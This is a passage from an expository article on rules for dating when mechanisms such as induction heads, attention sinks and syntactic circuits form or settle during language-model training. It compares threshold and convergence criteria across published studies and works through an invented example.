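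Some scores never level off. Suppose that, after its initial jump, a score gains 0.05 every time the number of tokens doubles. A rule that allows a change of at most 0.01 over the next 10 billion tokens would place convergence at 67 billion tokens. Halving the tolerance moves it to 139 billion, though nothing special happens to the score at either point. Requiring the score to be within 0.02 of its final value is no better, because that always places convergence about 76% of the way through training, whether the run lasts 100 billion tokens or a trillion. Critical slowing down can produce a similar drift. Measuring the slope against the logarithm of time, as Hoogland and colleagues do, works better here because the curve becomes a straight line, and a rule with a tolerance below its slope will correctly find no plateau.

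### Mechanisms that fade

Convergence rules work worst for mechanisms that form and then disappear. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. In every sequence, some of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so a model could copy the label from the context. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels instead. To find out which a model was doing, the team tested it on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels, which it could not have memorised.

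Accuracy on this test rose and later fell back, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, so it did not observe the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Deeper models lost the ability at about the same rate. Penalising large weights appeared to preserve the ability for as long as the team trained the models, unless the penalty was too strong.

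The conditions that Jia and colleagues use limit only how much the score can still gain. A transient mechanism would meet them at the top of a broad peak if the score stayed flat for about 16% of the run, and would be given a convergence date when it was about to fade. A stricter rule that limits later change in either direction would give no date until the score had settled again at its floor, by which time the mechanism would be gone. For a transient mechanism, it is better to report two threshold dates, one for when it appears and one for when it is lost.

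Singh and colleagues found that the decline came later, or was more gradual, when the data had many classes or when a few classes were much more common than the rest. They did not test large language models, but language has both properties, and they suggest this may be why nobody had documented the effect in language models. If they are right, a stable score at the end of a language model's training could simply mean that the run was too short to show the decline.

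In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later identified what replaces in-context learning in a smaller version of the task. They trained a two-layer model on sequences with two labelled images and a query. The model ended up with a hybrid strategy, in which it remembers which label belongs to the query but can produce that label only if it appears somewhere in the context. When the team swapped the two labels in the context, so that copying and memory gave opposite answers, the model mostly gave the copied answer early in training and the remembered one later. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, so even the point at which in-context learning counts as lost depends on the chosen threshold.

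Both strategies also use the second-layer heads to copy a label to the output. The first-layer heads at first attend to the previous token, as in an ordinary induction circuit, and later switch to attending to their own position. The fading of in-context learning therefore comes mainly from a change in the first layer. The team also found that in-context learning persists in a version of the task where the query is identical to one of the images in the context, instead of a different drawing of the same character.

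### What a settled score guarantees

Unlike a threshold date, a convergence date guarantees that the score will change by no more than the tolerance for the rest of the training run. Every later checkpoint will therefore give the same description of the mechanism, as far as that score measures it. Researchers who want to describe the mechanism in a finished model can study any checkpoint after convergence, and two teams that pick different ones should get the same answer. The guarantee requires a rule that limits both increases and decreases in the score, and it does not cover later training such as fine-tuning, which could change the score again.

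In the 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues checked more directly whether part of a model had settled by replacing the second layer of each saved checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Apart from the flat period at the start, the hybrid models behaved much like the original checkpoints. The second layer's function had therefore settled early, and a description of how it turns its input into output would have held for the rest of training. Its attention patterns, however, kept changing. On the swapped-label test, the second-layer heads first attended to the label next to the matching image and later to the remembered one, because the first layer was sending them different information. An attention score for those heads would have risen and then fallen, even though the function their weights computed stayed much the same.

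## When the score settles but the components keep changing

A score can stay level while new components take over from old ones. If one induction head fades as another strengthens, the model's highest prefix-matching score may barely change. To check whether the mechanism has settled, researchers list its components at each checkpoint and measure how much the lists overlap.

A common way to compare a circuit's components at two checkpoints is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a circuit consists of heads A, B and C at one checkpoint and B, C and D at a later one, the sets share two of four heads, so the overlap is 0.5. A convergence rule can use this overlap as its score.

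### Induction heads that leave and induction heads that change jobs

For Xu's induction heads, the Jaccard overlap between the first circuit and the final one was 0.33 in both Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu changed the threshold.

Different changes can produce the same overlap. Xu's counts imply that Pythia went from five heads to three, with two in both sets, which gives an overlap of 2/6. OLMo went from one head to three and kept the original, which gives 1/3. The number of attention sinks in Pythia grew from 7 to 63 and all of the original 7 remained, yet the overlap between the first and last sets is only 7/63, or 0.11. A low overlap can mean growth as well as replacement, so it helps to report components gained and lost separately.

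Comparing only the first and last sets also misses heads that pass the threshold and then fall below it in between. OLMo already had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens, but one of its final three passed the threshold only at the last checkpoint, so at least one of the earlier three must have fallen below it.

At formation, OLMoE's two strongest induction heads attended to the induction target about 165 and 156 times as much as to other positions. By the end of training, those ratios had fallen to 3 and 1.

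A head that loses the attention pattern may still contribute to the task. Xu tested this by removing such heads and measuring the model's accuracy on random sequences in which a token pair recurs. In Pythia, removing the three heads that lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first appeared, but did not lower it at the end of training. In OLMoE, removing the heads that lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.3 points at first and still lowered it by 4.0 points at the end.

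The difference depended on what the heads had become. All three Pythia heads had become attention sinks. One OLMoE head had also become an attention sink, and removing it alone had almost no effect. Another had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to that token's previous occurrence. Removing it caused a 3.1-point drop, although it no longer showed any induction pattern. A third OLMoE head had been a duplicate-token head throughout and had never shown the induction pattern. Removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

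Xu argues that these heads changed roles within the circuit, because finding the previous occurrence is itself a step in induction. The variant that Olsson and colleagues found in GPT-2 includes this step, although the textbook pair of heads does not. If Xu is right, a set of heads defined by one attention pattern omits others that the mechanism uses, and some heads that seem to have left the mechanism are still part of it under a different label.

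Some of Xu's evidence is weak. The study covered one training run per model, and only OLMoE had heads that became duplicate-token heads. Accuracy on the test was just 4–5% by the end of training. Pythia's must once have been at least 10.2%, because removing three heads earlier in training lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points. The induction ability therefore seems to have weakened on this test, although Xu describes it as stable while its heads change.

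### Following 169 pieces of Python

Neurons allow a much finer comparison than heads. A neuron here is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. In *Representational drift in a code model*, an unreviewed preprint, Piotr Wilam tracked the neurons that respond to 169 Python "constructs", such as the keyword *for*, the built-in function *len* and the list comprehension. The study used 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder-1.5B, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate.

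For each construct, Wilam generated prompts in which a token serves its grammatical function and others in which the same token appears in a string, a comment or a name. A neuron's score is its average activation in the first group minus its average in the second, divided by its ordinary variation. The 5% of neurons with the highest scores (7,373 of 147,456) are the construct's "carriers", though the model need not use all of them to process the construct. The average neuron belongs to more than eight of the 169 carrier sets.

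Changing the prompts would change the set of carriers somewhat, even at a single checkpoint. Wilam therefore generated the whole collection of prompts twice and found the carriers from each. At a trained checkpoint, the two sets typically shared 84% of their members, whereas two random sets would share 5%. The other 16% is noise, so only turnover above that level counts as real change between checkpoints.

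For 16 of the constructs, the grammar dictates or strongly limits the next token at some position. After *for x in y*, for example, a colon must follow. These positions allowed Wilam to compare what the model could do with the neurons that responded:

- **Loss** at these positions had stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, 4% of the way through training. After that, 20 of the 24 loss curves stayed flat, four rose and none fell.
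- **Reliance** on the carriers grew. Removing them raised the loss by more than removing a random set of the same size did. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end.
- **Membership**, which Wilam could measure for all 169 constructs, was still changing at the end of training.

The later growth in reliance is less certain than the earlier. The 95% intervals at 84 billion tokens (0.03 to 0.66) and at the end of training (0.10 to 0.70) overlap heavily. The number of constructs whose carriers mattered more than each of 320 random sets rose from two to eight by 84 billion tokens, then stayed at eight.

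Wilam also took the carriers measured at 84 billion tokens and removed them from the model at the end of training, when only 14% of them were still in the current set. Removing them raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons did, a difference not clearly distinguishable from zero, and by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers. Other neurons had apparently taken over most of the work, even though the loss had hardly changed over that period.

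### A convergence rule for sets

Before examining the data, Wilam wrote down the hypothesis that most constructs' carriers would settle during the run, along with a rule for dating when they did. The rule compares each checkpoint with a later one that has seen 1.25 to 2 times as many tokens. It divides the share of carriers kept between the two by the share on which the duplicate measurements agree. A construct counts as settled when this ratio passes 0.70 and stays above it until the end of the run.

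This is a fairly lenient level. If the duplicates agree on 84% of the set, a result of 0.70 means the partner has kept about 59% of it (0.70 × 84%). A set could therefore lose a quarter of its members beyond noise and still count as "settled".

The twelve false dates at 1.527 trillion tokens arose mainly because the partner checkpoints were too close. The further apart two checkpoints are, the fewer carriers they share. The median overlap was 0.73 for partners with 1.2 to 1.35 times as many tokens, but 0.61 for those with 1.65 to 2.1 times as many, so the threshold of 0.70 lay between them. Near the end of training, only close partners were available because more distant ones would have fallen after the last checkpoint. This raised the overlap even if the sets were changing as fast as before. Measured from the same checkpoint, one construct scored 0.611 with a partner at 1.56 times the tokens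 and 0.717 with one at 1.25 times.

A second version of the rule, which placed the partner a fixed number of steps later, failed in much the same way. It gave 13 dates, all at the last checkpoint it could use, where the partner happened to be closer than at other late checkpoints.

Besides requiring an observed crossing with checkpoints on both sides, Wilam's corrected rule has two further conditions:

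- both versions of the rule must give the same date;
- in the version based on token ratios, the result must stay above the threshold at every available partner distance, from the crossing to the end.

A date that falls in the last two checkpoints counts as censored, because too few later checkpoints exist to confirm it.

Under these conditions, the ratio version gave no dates, because 159 constructs were censored and the other 10 crossed the threshold only temporarily. The fixed-step version still gave its 13 dates, but the two versions agreed on a date for none of the 169 constructs.

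Comparing checkpoints a fixed distance apart gives better evidence of continuing change than a censored result, which doesn't prove it. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the share of carriers lost beyond noise fell from 40% at 84 billion tokens to 30% late in the run. The sets were changing more slowly, but still by about twice the noise.

The ratio version is also poor at detecting that kind of slowing, because the gap between compared checkpoints grows during training. A checkpoint at 84 billion tokens is compared with one trained on 1.25 times as many tokens, which is 5,000 steps later. At 1.527 trillion tokens, the same ratio gives a gap of 91,000 steps. The set then has to change much less per step to get the same result.

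### Could the rule have found a settling date?

A count of zero is informative only if the rule would have detected a set that did settle. Wilam tested this by altering the measured curves so that they settled at a known point in training, with noise taken from other constructs' curves. The settling was either abrupt or gradual, and it began at one of five points between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each combination had 338 test curves.

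The corrected rule detected over 99% of the abrupt cases at every date. It detected over 99% of the gradual cases up to 500 billion tokens but none at 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion, because those curves were still levelling off when the data ended. It gave no dates for 338 unaltered curves, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1%. The dates it gave were on or after the true ones, so any date from this rule is an upper bound on the true date.

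These results rule out abrupt settling of the kind Wilam tested between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and gradual settling before about 500 billion. The carriers may still have begun to settle gradually later, which would fit the slowing.

Wilam corrected the rule after reading the data and discloses this with a dated log of the changes. The test also used the curves that had exposed the rule's faults, so it is not an independent check. This is less worrying because the corrections removed dates that would have supported Wilam's own hypothesis. The original rule also dated only 12 of 169 constructs, so the conclusion that most did not settle holds under either version.

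### Why the carriers might keep changing

Neurons that left a set returned to it at a later checkpoint in 57% of departures, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. The median absence was 10,000 steps. But the set as a whole never returned to an earlier composition. Wilam infers that a lasting pool of neurons can carry each construct, and that the set at each checkpoint is a different sample from that pool.

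About a third of the turnover came from neurons that narrowly crossed the 5% cut-off. Narrow crossings cannot fully explain it, because Wilam repeated the analysis with five other cut-offs and no construct settled under any of them.

Wilam favors the explanation that many combinations of neurons can do the same job and that noise in training moves the network among them. If so, a constant learning rate might keep the sets changing indefinitely. OpenCoder's developers also trained a short branch in which the learning rate fell, and the sets changed more slowly for all 169 constructs. However, the training data changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the slowing. Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, with a constant learning rate in one run and a falling rate in the other.

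The branch also shows how easily a short record can look like stability. It was so short that neighbouring sets had little time to diverge, and all 169 constructs counted as settled under the original rule at the branch's first checkpoint.

### A grammar circuit that shrinks and reroutes

Neurons were much more persistent in a study of English grammar. In the peer-reviewed paper *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) examined how Pythia models make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinet is". They studied Pythia 1B and ten runs of Pythia 410M with different random seeds.

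The team estimated how much each neuron at the subject position supported the correct verb and ranked the neurons accordingly. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activity with its average had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing it with activity from the matching sentence about "keys" had to move the prediction at least halfway towards "are".

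They ran the same two tests on the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, and scored each head by the lower of its two results. The table shows the results for Pythia 1B, with Jaccard overlaps calculated from the team's counts.

| Step | Neurons needed | Also in the previous set | Jaccard overlap with previous set | Leading layer-15 head | Layer-13 head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
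| 2,000 | 555 | – | – | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 0.12 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 0.47 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 0.50 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 0.48 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 0.67 | 4% | 67% |

Accuracy was 99.0% at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end, so the model had learned agreement before most of this reorganisation took place.

The choice of overlap measure strongly affects how stable the neurons look. Yao and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set, which gives an overlap of 84% between steps 2,000 and 5,000 and at least 94% from then on. This suggests that the circuit settled early. The Jaccard overlap also accounts for changes in set size, and it exceeds 0.6 only between the last two checkpoints. The two results are compatible because most of the final neurons were present early, along with hundreds of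 others that later dropped out of the circuit.

The heads changed more than the neurons did. A layer-15 head was the most important at first, but a layer-13 head gradually replaced it. To find out which head each neuron worked through, the team altered the neuron's activity twice, the second time holding fixed one head's input from the neuron's position. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Most of the important neurons worked through the layer-15 head early on and through the layer-13 head later, so many of the same neurons remained but their connections changed.

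Rerouting was common in the smaller models too. The leading head changed in six of the ten runs, and the top three heads changed in all ten. Neurons mostly persisted, except in two runs that had spikes in training loss. In one of these, none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 was among the 30 needed at the end, although the model had not lost its ability to make verbs agree. In the other, the model lost much of that ability and relearned it, and only one of the 35 earlier neurons remained in the final set of 255.

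### Whole layers, connections and learned features

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied larger components in Pythia 1B. Their "nodes" are whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and their "edges" are the connections between nodes. They asked how the model uses the role that a missing word will play in a sentence. After "The courier delivered the package to the", it should predict a destination such as "office". If the sentence ends in "with the" instead, it should predict an instrument such as "truck". At each checkpoint, they kept the 200 edges with the largest estimated effect on the prediction.

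Their rule dates consolidation to the first checkpoint whose most important nodes have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.6 with those at a later checkpoint, if this holds for two checkpoints in a row. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.6 share 75% of their members. The rule gave step 128 for instruments and locations, step 5,000 for times and step 50,000 for beneficiaries. The team wrote in the caption of their table that all the roles consolidate within about 2,000 steps, but the dates for times and beneficiaries are later than that.

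The earliest dates may also be too early, because the rule does not require the overlap to stay high after the second checkpoint. It also has the problem Wilam had with partner checkpoints. Pythia's first checkpoints are very close together, so if step 128 is paired with the next saved checkpoint, the nodes have had only 128 steps to change.

The team also reports that the circuits became necessary at step 32 for instruments, 128 for locations and 512 for times, with no date for beneficiaries. Another reason for caution about these dates is that the measure divides the circuit's accuracy by the whole model's, after subtracting a baseline from both, and early in training the model's accuracy may be barely above that baseline. Yao and colleagues left the earliest checkpoints out of their table of heads because dividing by a near-zero preference gave unstable results.

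Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the circuits formed by gradual refinement, not by a phase transition. As evidence, they cite the wide confidence intervals from their attempt to locate a sudden change. For times, the interval runs from step 128 to step 114,000. An interval that wide shows that the method could not locate a jump, but doesn't show that none occurred. Their plots of circuit size and edge density support a gradual account better, since both change fairly smoothly.

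Edges appear less conserved than nodes, at least between models. Pythia 1B and a Llama model of similar size had an overlap of 0.51 for the most important nodes but only 0.14 for edges. Both models were finished, so the comparison does not show how fast edges change within one training run.

A different approach tracks what the network represents without first choosing any components. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders and compared each feature's importance at each checkpoint. Crosscoders are related to sparse autoencoders, and these ones described the hidden states of two or three checkpoints with one shared list of features. One feature responded to the word ending "-ans", as in "vans". Its importance was split 53%, 33% and 15% between checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

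Simple or uninterpretable features generally faded, while grammar detectors appeared and had strengthened by the time the model had trained on 286 billion tokens. This is evidence of consolidation, but the set of active features still changed. The crosscoders also worked less well when the checkpoints were far apart. More features went unused, and the reconstructed hidden states raised the model's loss by about 0.35, compared with mostly under 0.2 when they were closer together.

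### How much the choice of component explains

Some of the disagreement arises because the components being compared differ in size. Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward layers, so its circuits draw on just 144 nodes. Each feed-forward layer counts as one node but contains 8,192 neurons, so all the neurons that matter for a task could be replaced by others in the same layer without changing the list of nodes. Stable nodes are therefore compatible with the turnover that Wilam found among neurons.

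A learned feature can also persist while the neurons that produce it change. A crosscoder allows for this because it identifies a feature by which inputs activate it and learns separately how that feature appears in each checkpoint's hidden states.

But finer components do not always change faster. In Pythia 1B, the neurons that Yao and colleagues tracked were more persistent than the heads. Yao and colleagues selected a few dozen neurons for their effect on the answer, while Wilam selected thousands for how strongly they responded. A large set chosen by response probably includes many neurons that the model hardly uses for the task, and training does little to keep those in place.

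Neither set size nor selection method seems to be a complete explanation. Wilam's carriers failed to settle even in sets of around 750 neurons, although those sets are still much larger than the agreement circuit. Wilam also cites *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026), which selected neurons in OLMo-7B by their contribution to 906 facts and found that the top 1% of neurons overlapped by at most 10.2% between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart.

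The studies also differ in the model, the task and the learning-rate schedule. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant over the period that Wilam studied, whereas Pythia's fell during training. That fall could by itself have made Pythia's neurons more stable. None of these studies compared neurons chosen by their response with neurons chosen by their effect for the same task in the same run. The choice of component explains part of the difference, but nobody can yet say how much.

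### A function can form before its parts settle

Yao and colleagues' results show why "the circuit formed at step 2,000" is ambiguous. By then, Pythia 1B could make verbs agree, and researchers could use interventions to identify components responsible for this, so in that sense a circuit had formed. But the layer-13 head that accounts for most of this behavior in the finished model scored under 4% at that point, so the circuit that researchers would find there had not yet formed.

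Whether a mechanism stays the same when its components change depends on whether "mechanism" refers to the computation or to the components. According to Yao and colleagues, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) found that the algorithm behind several tasks stayed the same while the components changed. If so, the computation has one formation date, and each set of components that carries it out has another. By 84 billion tokens of training, the model had learned to predict the tokens that the grammar of Wilam's constructs requires, but the components behind those constructs may never get a formation date.

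A common shortcut for dating a mechanism's formation is to find the important heads in the finished model and trace their scores backwards. In Pythia 1B, this would give a date that is too late, because the layer-13 head first scores above 50% at step 50,000, long after the model had learned agreement. Following the early layer-15 head forwards would make the mechanism seem to disappear, because that head's score falls by half between steps 5,000 and 18,000. Searching all the heads again at each checkpoint avoids both errors.

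## One training run dated by several rules

An invented training run with eight checkpoints illustrates how far apart threshold and convergence dates can be on one curve. At each checkpoint, researchers record the highest prefix-matching score of any attention head.

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

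The noise floor is 0.03. The researchers set the detection level at 0.06, twice the floor, so that one slightly high reading doesn't count as an onset.

Because the step count doubles each time, it makes sense to interpolate on a logarithmic axis. If the score goes from *s_a* at step *t_a* to *s_b* at step *t_b*, it reaches a level *L* in between at

$$t_L = t_a\left(\frac{t_b}{t_a}\right)^{(L-s_a)/(s_b-s_a)}.$$

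Here *t_b*/*t_a* is always 2.

### Five dates for one curve

| Rule | Level | Fraction of the way to the next checkpoint | Date (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.06 | – | between 4,000 and 8,000 |
| Half of the range above the floor | 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.39 | (0.39 − 0.22)/(0.61 − 0.22) = 0.436 | 8,000 × 2^0.436 ≈ 10,800 |
| Fixed level | 0.50 | (0.50 − 0.22)/(0.61 − 0.22) = 0.718 | 8,000 × 2^0.718 ≈ 13,200 |
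| 90% of the range above the floor | 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.678 | (0.678 − 0.61)/(0.70 − 0.61) = 0.756 | 16,000 × 2^0.756 ≈ 27,000 |
| Within 0.02 of the last score | 0.73 | – | from 64,000 |

The convergence date is at least eight times as late as the onset, although all five dates describe the same eight scores.

The onset is given as an interval because interpolation is least reliable there. The formula would put it at about step 4,170, but that assumes the score began to climb right after step 4,000. The interval also depends on the detection level. If the level were the noise floor itself, the score of 0.05 at step 4,000 would already count, and the onset would fall between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

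The three-segment fit that Aoyama and colleagues use also gives a date near the onset. Its first knot falls at about step 6,000 when the scores are fitted against log steps. But the fit has six free parameters for only eight scores, so it would fit almost any curve of roughly this shape.

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a rule much like the one in the fixed-level row. It dates formation by the first crossing of 0.5, with interpolation on log steps. Dong used the strength of a model's previous-token head to predict these dates in models held out of the fit. Dong checked the rule by repeating the test with levels of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, each with linear and logarithmic interpolation. The median error ranged from 4.4% to 13.0% across the six combinations.

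In the invented run, the choice of threshold affects the date much more than the interpolation method does. Linear interpolation on ordinary steps moves the 0.5 crossing only from step 13,200 to step 13,700. But the score crosses 0.3 at about step 9,200 and doesn't reach 0.7 until step 32,000, because by then it is climbing slowly.

### If the run ends early

Suppose the same run had stopped at step 32,000. The onset and the 0.5 crossing would not change. The highest score would be 0.70, so the half-range level would fall from 0.39 to 0.365. The score reaches that level 37% of the way from step 8,000 to step 16,000, at about step 10,400, so the half-range date would move by only 4%. The 90% date would move much more, from step 27,000 to step 19,100, because the curve is flatter there and a small change in level shifts the crossing by many steps.

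The convergence date would be step 32,000, the last checkpoint, because no earlier score is within 0.02 of the final score. If training had stopped at step 16,000 or continued to step 64,000, the convergence date would again be the last checkpoint, so in those runs it would only show when training ended.

Even in the full run, only one later checkpoint supports the date of 64,000. The corrected rule in *Representational drift in a code model* requires two such checkpoints, so it would treat this date as censored. Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a flat stretch after the date. They also apply their convergence rule only in retrospect and use a separate rule to decide when to stop training.

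The half-range rule also fails if the run ends early enough. If the last checkpoint were at step 8,000, the highest score would be 0.22 and the rule would give a date of about step 5,400, half the date from the full run. A fixed level of 0.5 would correctly give no date.

When researchers average over many runs, leaving out those without a date makes formation look earlier than it is, because the slowest runs are the most likely to lack one. Dong instead counts each undated run as later than any observed date when taking a median. To test this, Dong doubled the length of the experiments that contained such runs. The medians had been exactly right in all three cases, while medians that left out the undated runs had been 15–19% too low.

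### Xu's dates as intervals

Xu's preprint dates each milestone to the first checkpoint that meets its criterion, using at most ten checkpoints per model. By this rule, induction heads form in OLMo 1B at 23 billion tokens (at least three heads above the threshold) and attention sinks at 264 billion (at least half of all heads). In OLMoE, the dates are 20 billion and 419 billion. Xu concludes that sinks take 11.5 times as many tokens to form as induction heads in OLMo and 21 times as many in OLMoE.

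Each of these dates is only the end of an interval that begins at the previous checkpoint:

| Model | Induction heads (billion tokens) | Half of all heads are sinks (billion tokens) | How many times later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10–23 | 117–264 | 5 to 26 |
| OLMoE | by 20 | 104–419 | at least 5 |

OLMoE's developers released no checkpoint before 20 billion tokens, so that date is only an upper bound, and the data set no upper limit on the ratio. Under Xu's milestones, the gap is at least fivefold in both models, but the data do not show that it is larger in OLMoE.

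The date of 419 billion tokens also depends on just a few heads. At that checkpoint, 130 of OLMoE's 256 heads (50.8%) were sinks. With three fewer sinks, the date would have moved to the next checkpoint, at 838 billion tokens.

The share of OLMo's heads with sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, so milestones of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% all get the same date. Xu describes this as a sharp phase transition with a discontinuous jump, but acknowledges that more closely spaced checkpoints could change that conclusion. The rise was steeper than in OLMoE, where the token count grew more than tenfold during a similar increase. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia 1B's training run, so the sinks could have spread quite gradually between them.

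Xu dates induction heads in Pythia 1B to about 6 billion tokens, but the main set of checkpoints has none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion. To check whether the noise floor drifts during training, Xu also measured the model at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The strongest head at that step already attended to the induction target about 125 times as much as to other positions, well above the threshold of 50, so the first head had passed the threshold by then. Aoyama and Wilcox gave a similar date for Pythia, about 2 billion tokens, so part of the apparent disagreement came from the spacing of Xu's checkpoints.

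The interval between checks also affects whether a prediction counts as correct. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) defines the "observed crossing interval" as the gap between the last check below a criterion and the first that meets it. One of its measures counts a predicted date as agreeing with the observed one if they differ by no more than this interval. In the experiment that uses this measure, the median interval was 943 epochs (passes through the training data) for the shallowest tasks and 58.5 for the deepest. An error of the same size can therefore count as agreement for the shallowest tasks and as a miss for the deepest.

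### Which conclusions survive a change of rule

Xu counts induction heads in absolute numbers and sinks as a share of all heads. Three heads are about 1% of OLMo's 256, so most mechanisms will reach a 50% milestone later. We can use the preprint's counts to date both events by the same rule. The table gives the resulting intervals in billions of tokens, with induction heads first and sinks second.

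| Rule for both events | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three heads | 1–6; 1–6 | 10–23; 52–117 | by 20; by 20 |
| Half of the final number | by 6; 6–21 | by 23; 117–264 | by 20; 41–104 |
| Every final head present | 21–80; 80–300 | 1,350–3,048; 264–1,350 | 838–1,677; 3,355–5,117 |

If three heads are enough to count either mechanism as formed, induction heads form before sinks only in OLMo. In the other two models, both form in the same interval, so their order is unknown. Xu uses a looser attention threshold for sinks than for induction heads, which could make sinks appear too early. But Xu's separate comparison of early and final circuits still shows seven early sinks in Pythia and four in OLMoE, more than the three required.

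If a mechanism counts as formed once it has half of its final number of heads, induction heads come first in all three models, but the gap in Pythia is much smaller. Half of Pythia's 128 heads are sinks only at 300 billion tokens. It ends with 74 sinks, however, and already has 38, just over half of that total, at 21 billion.

The last rule dates formation to the first checkpoint at which every head in the final set passes the threshold. In OLMo this reverses the order, because the third induction head appears only at the final checkpoint, whereas the number of sinks reaches its final value of 207 by 1,350 billion tokens. (Xu reports that heads never stop being sinks, so an equal number implies the same set.) The reversal depends on that one induction head, whose final ratio is 56 against a threshold of 50, and there is no later checkpoint to show whether it would have stayed above the threshold.

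It is also unclear whether the first sink or the first induction head appears earlier. OLMo's first sink appears at 10 billion tokens. According to Xu's text, the first induction head also appears at about 10 billion, but a table of how many final heads the test finds at each stage implies that one was already there at 2 billion. The first sink later disappears, which conflicts with the claim that heads never stop being sinks.

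The data therefore support Xu's broader conclusion better than they support the ratios. In all three models, with one training run per model, induction heads reach a substantial share of their final number before sinks do. The data do not support a particular ratio between the dates, or a claim that induction heads start forming first in every model.

### Studies that apply more than one rule to the same runs

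The closest published comparison seems to concern behaviour instead of mechanisms. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 simple tasks, such as copying, forming plurals and translating words, in models from the OLMo, Pythia and LLM360 families. They dated each task by a fixed accuracy level and by a fraction of the model's own best accuracy on that task. They then measured how well pairs of models agreed on the order of the tasks, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over 36 pairs of models:

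| Rule | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy above 50% | 0.86 |
| Accuracy above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of the model's best accuracy | 0.53 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy | 0.50 |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their paper's main claim, that language models learn skills in a consistent order, holds only when fixed accuracy levels are used to date learning. They suggest that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score early without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best accuracy is 4% reaches the halfway mark at 2%.

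The treatment of unlearned tasks may also contribute. Under a fixed level, Liu and colleagues group all the tasks a model never learns at the end of its order. If two models fail the same hard tasks, those tasks therefore come last in both orders. Under a relative level, each of these tasks gets its own date, based largely on noise. The high correlations may therefore come partly from models failing the same tasks, and the order in which they learn the rest may be less similar.

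Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, dated the onset and plateau of two scores in the same Pythia runs, reading the dates off the curves without a formal rule. The first score was the probability of a correct word form, such as "books" after "I love", compared with that of an incorrect one, such as "book". It began to rise by about 100 million tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The second was the similarity between a word's embedding (the vector that represents it in the model) and its embedding at the end of training. It began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

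Word forms therefore came first under both rules, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the difference in plateau dates may come from the choice of scores. Unlike the first score, the second compares each checkpoint with the last one, so it must reach its maximum at the end of training and will keep rising for as long as the embeddings move.

The study of subject–verb agreement by Yao and colleagues comes closer to dating one mechanism in two ways. At step 512, no model got even 2% of sentence pairs right, but by step 2,000 the median accuracy in ten runs of Pythia 410M was 96.9%, so a threshold on accuracy gives a date between those steps. The number of neurons the circuit needed levelled off only about halfway through training, at roughly step 70,000. In the two runs with loss spikes, that number rose sharply again at around steps 83,000 and 123,000, so a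 convergence date assigned before the spikes would have been wrong.

### Choosing a rule for the purpose

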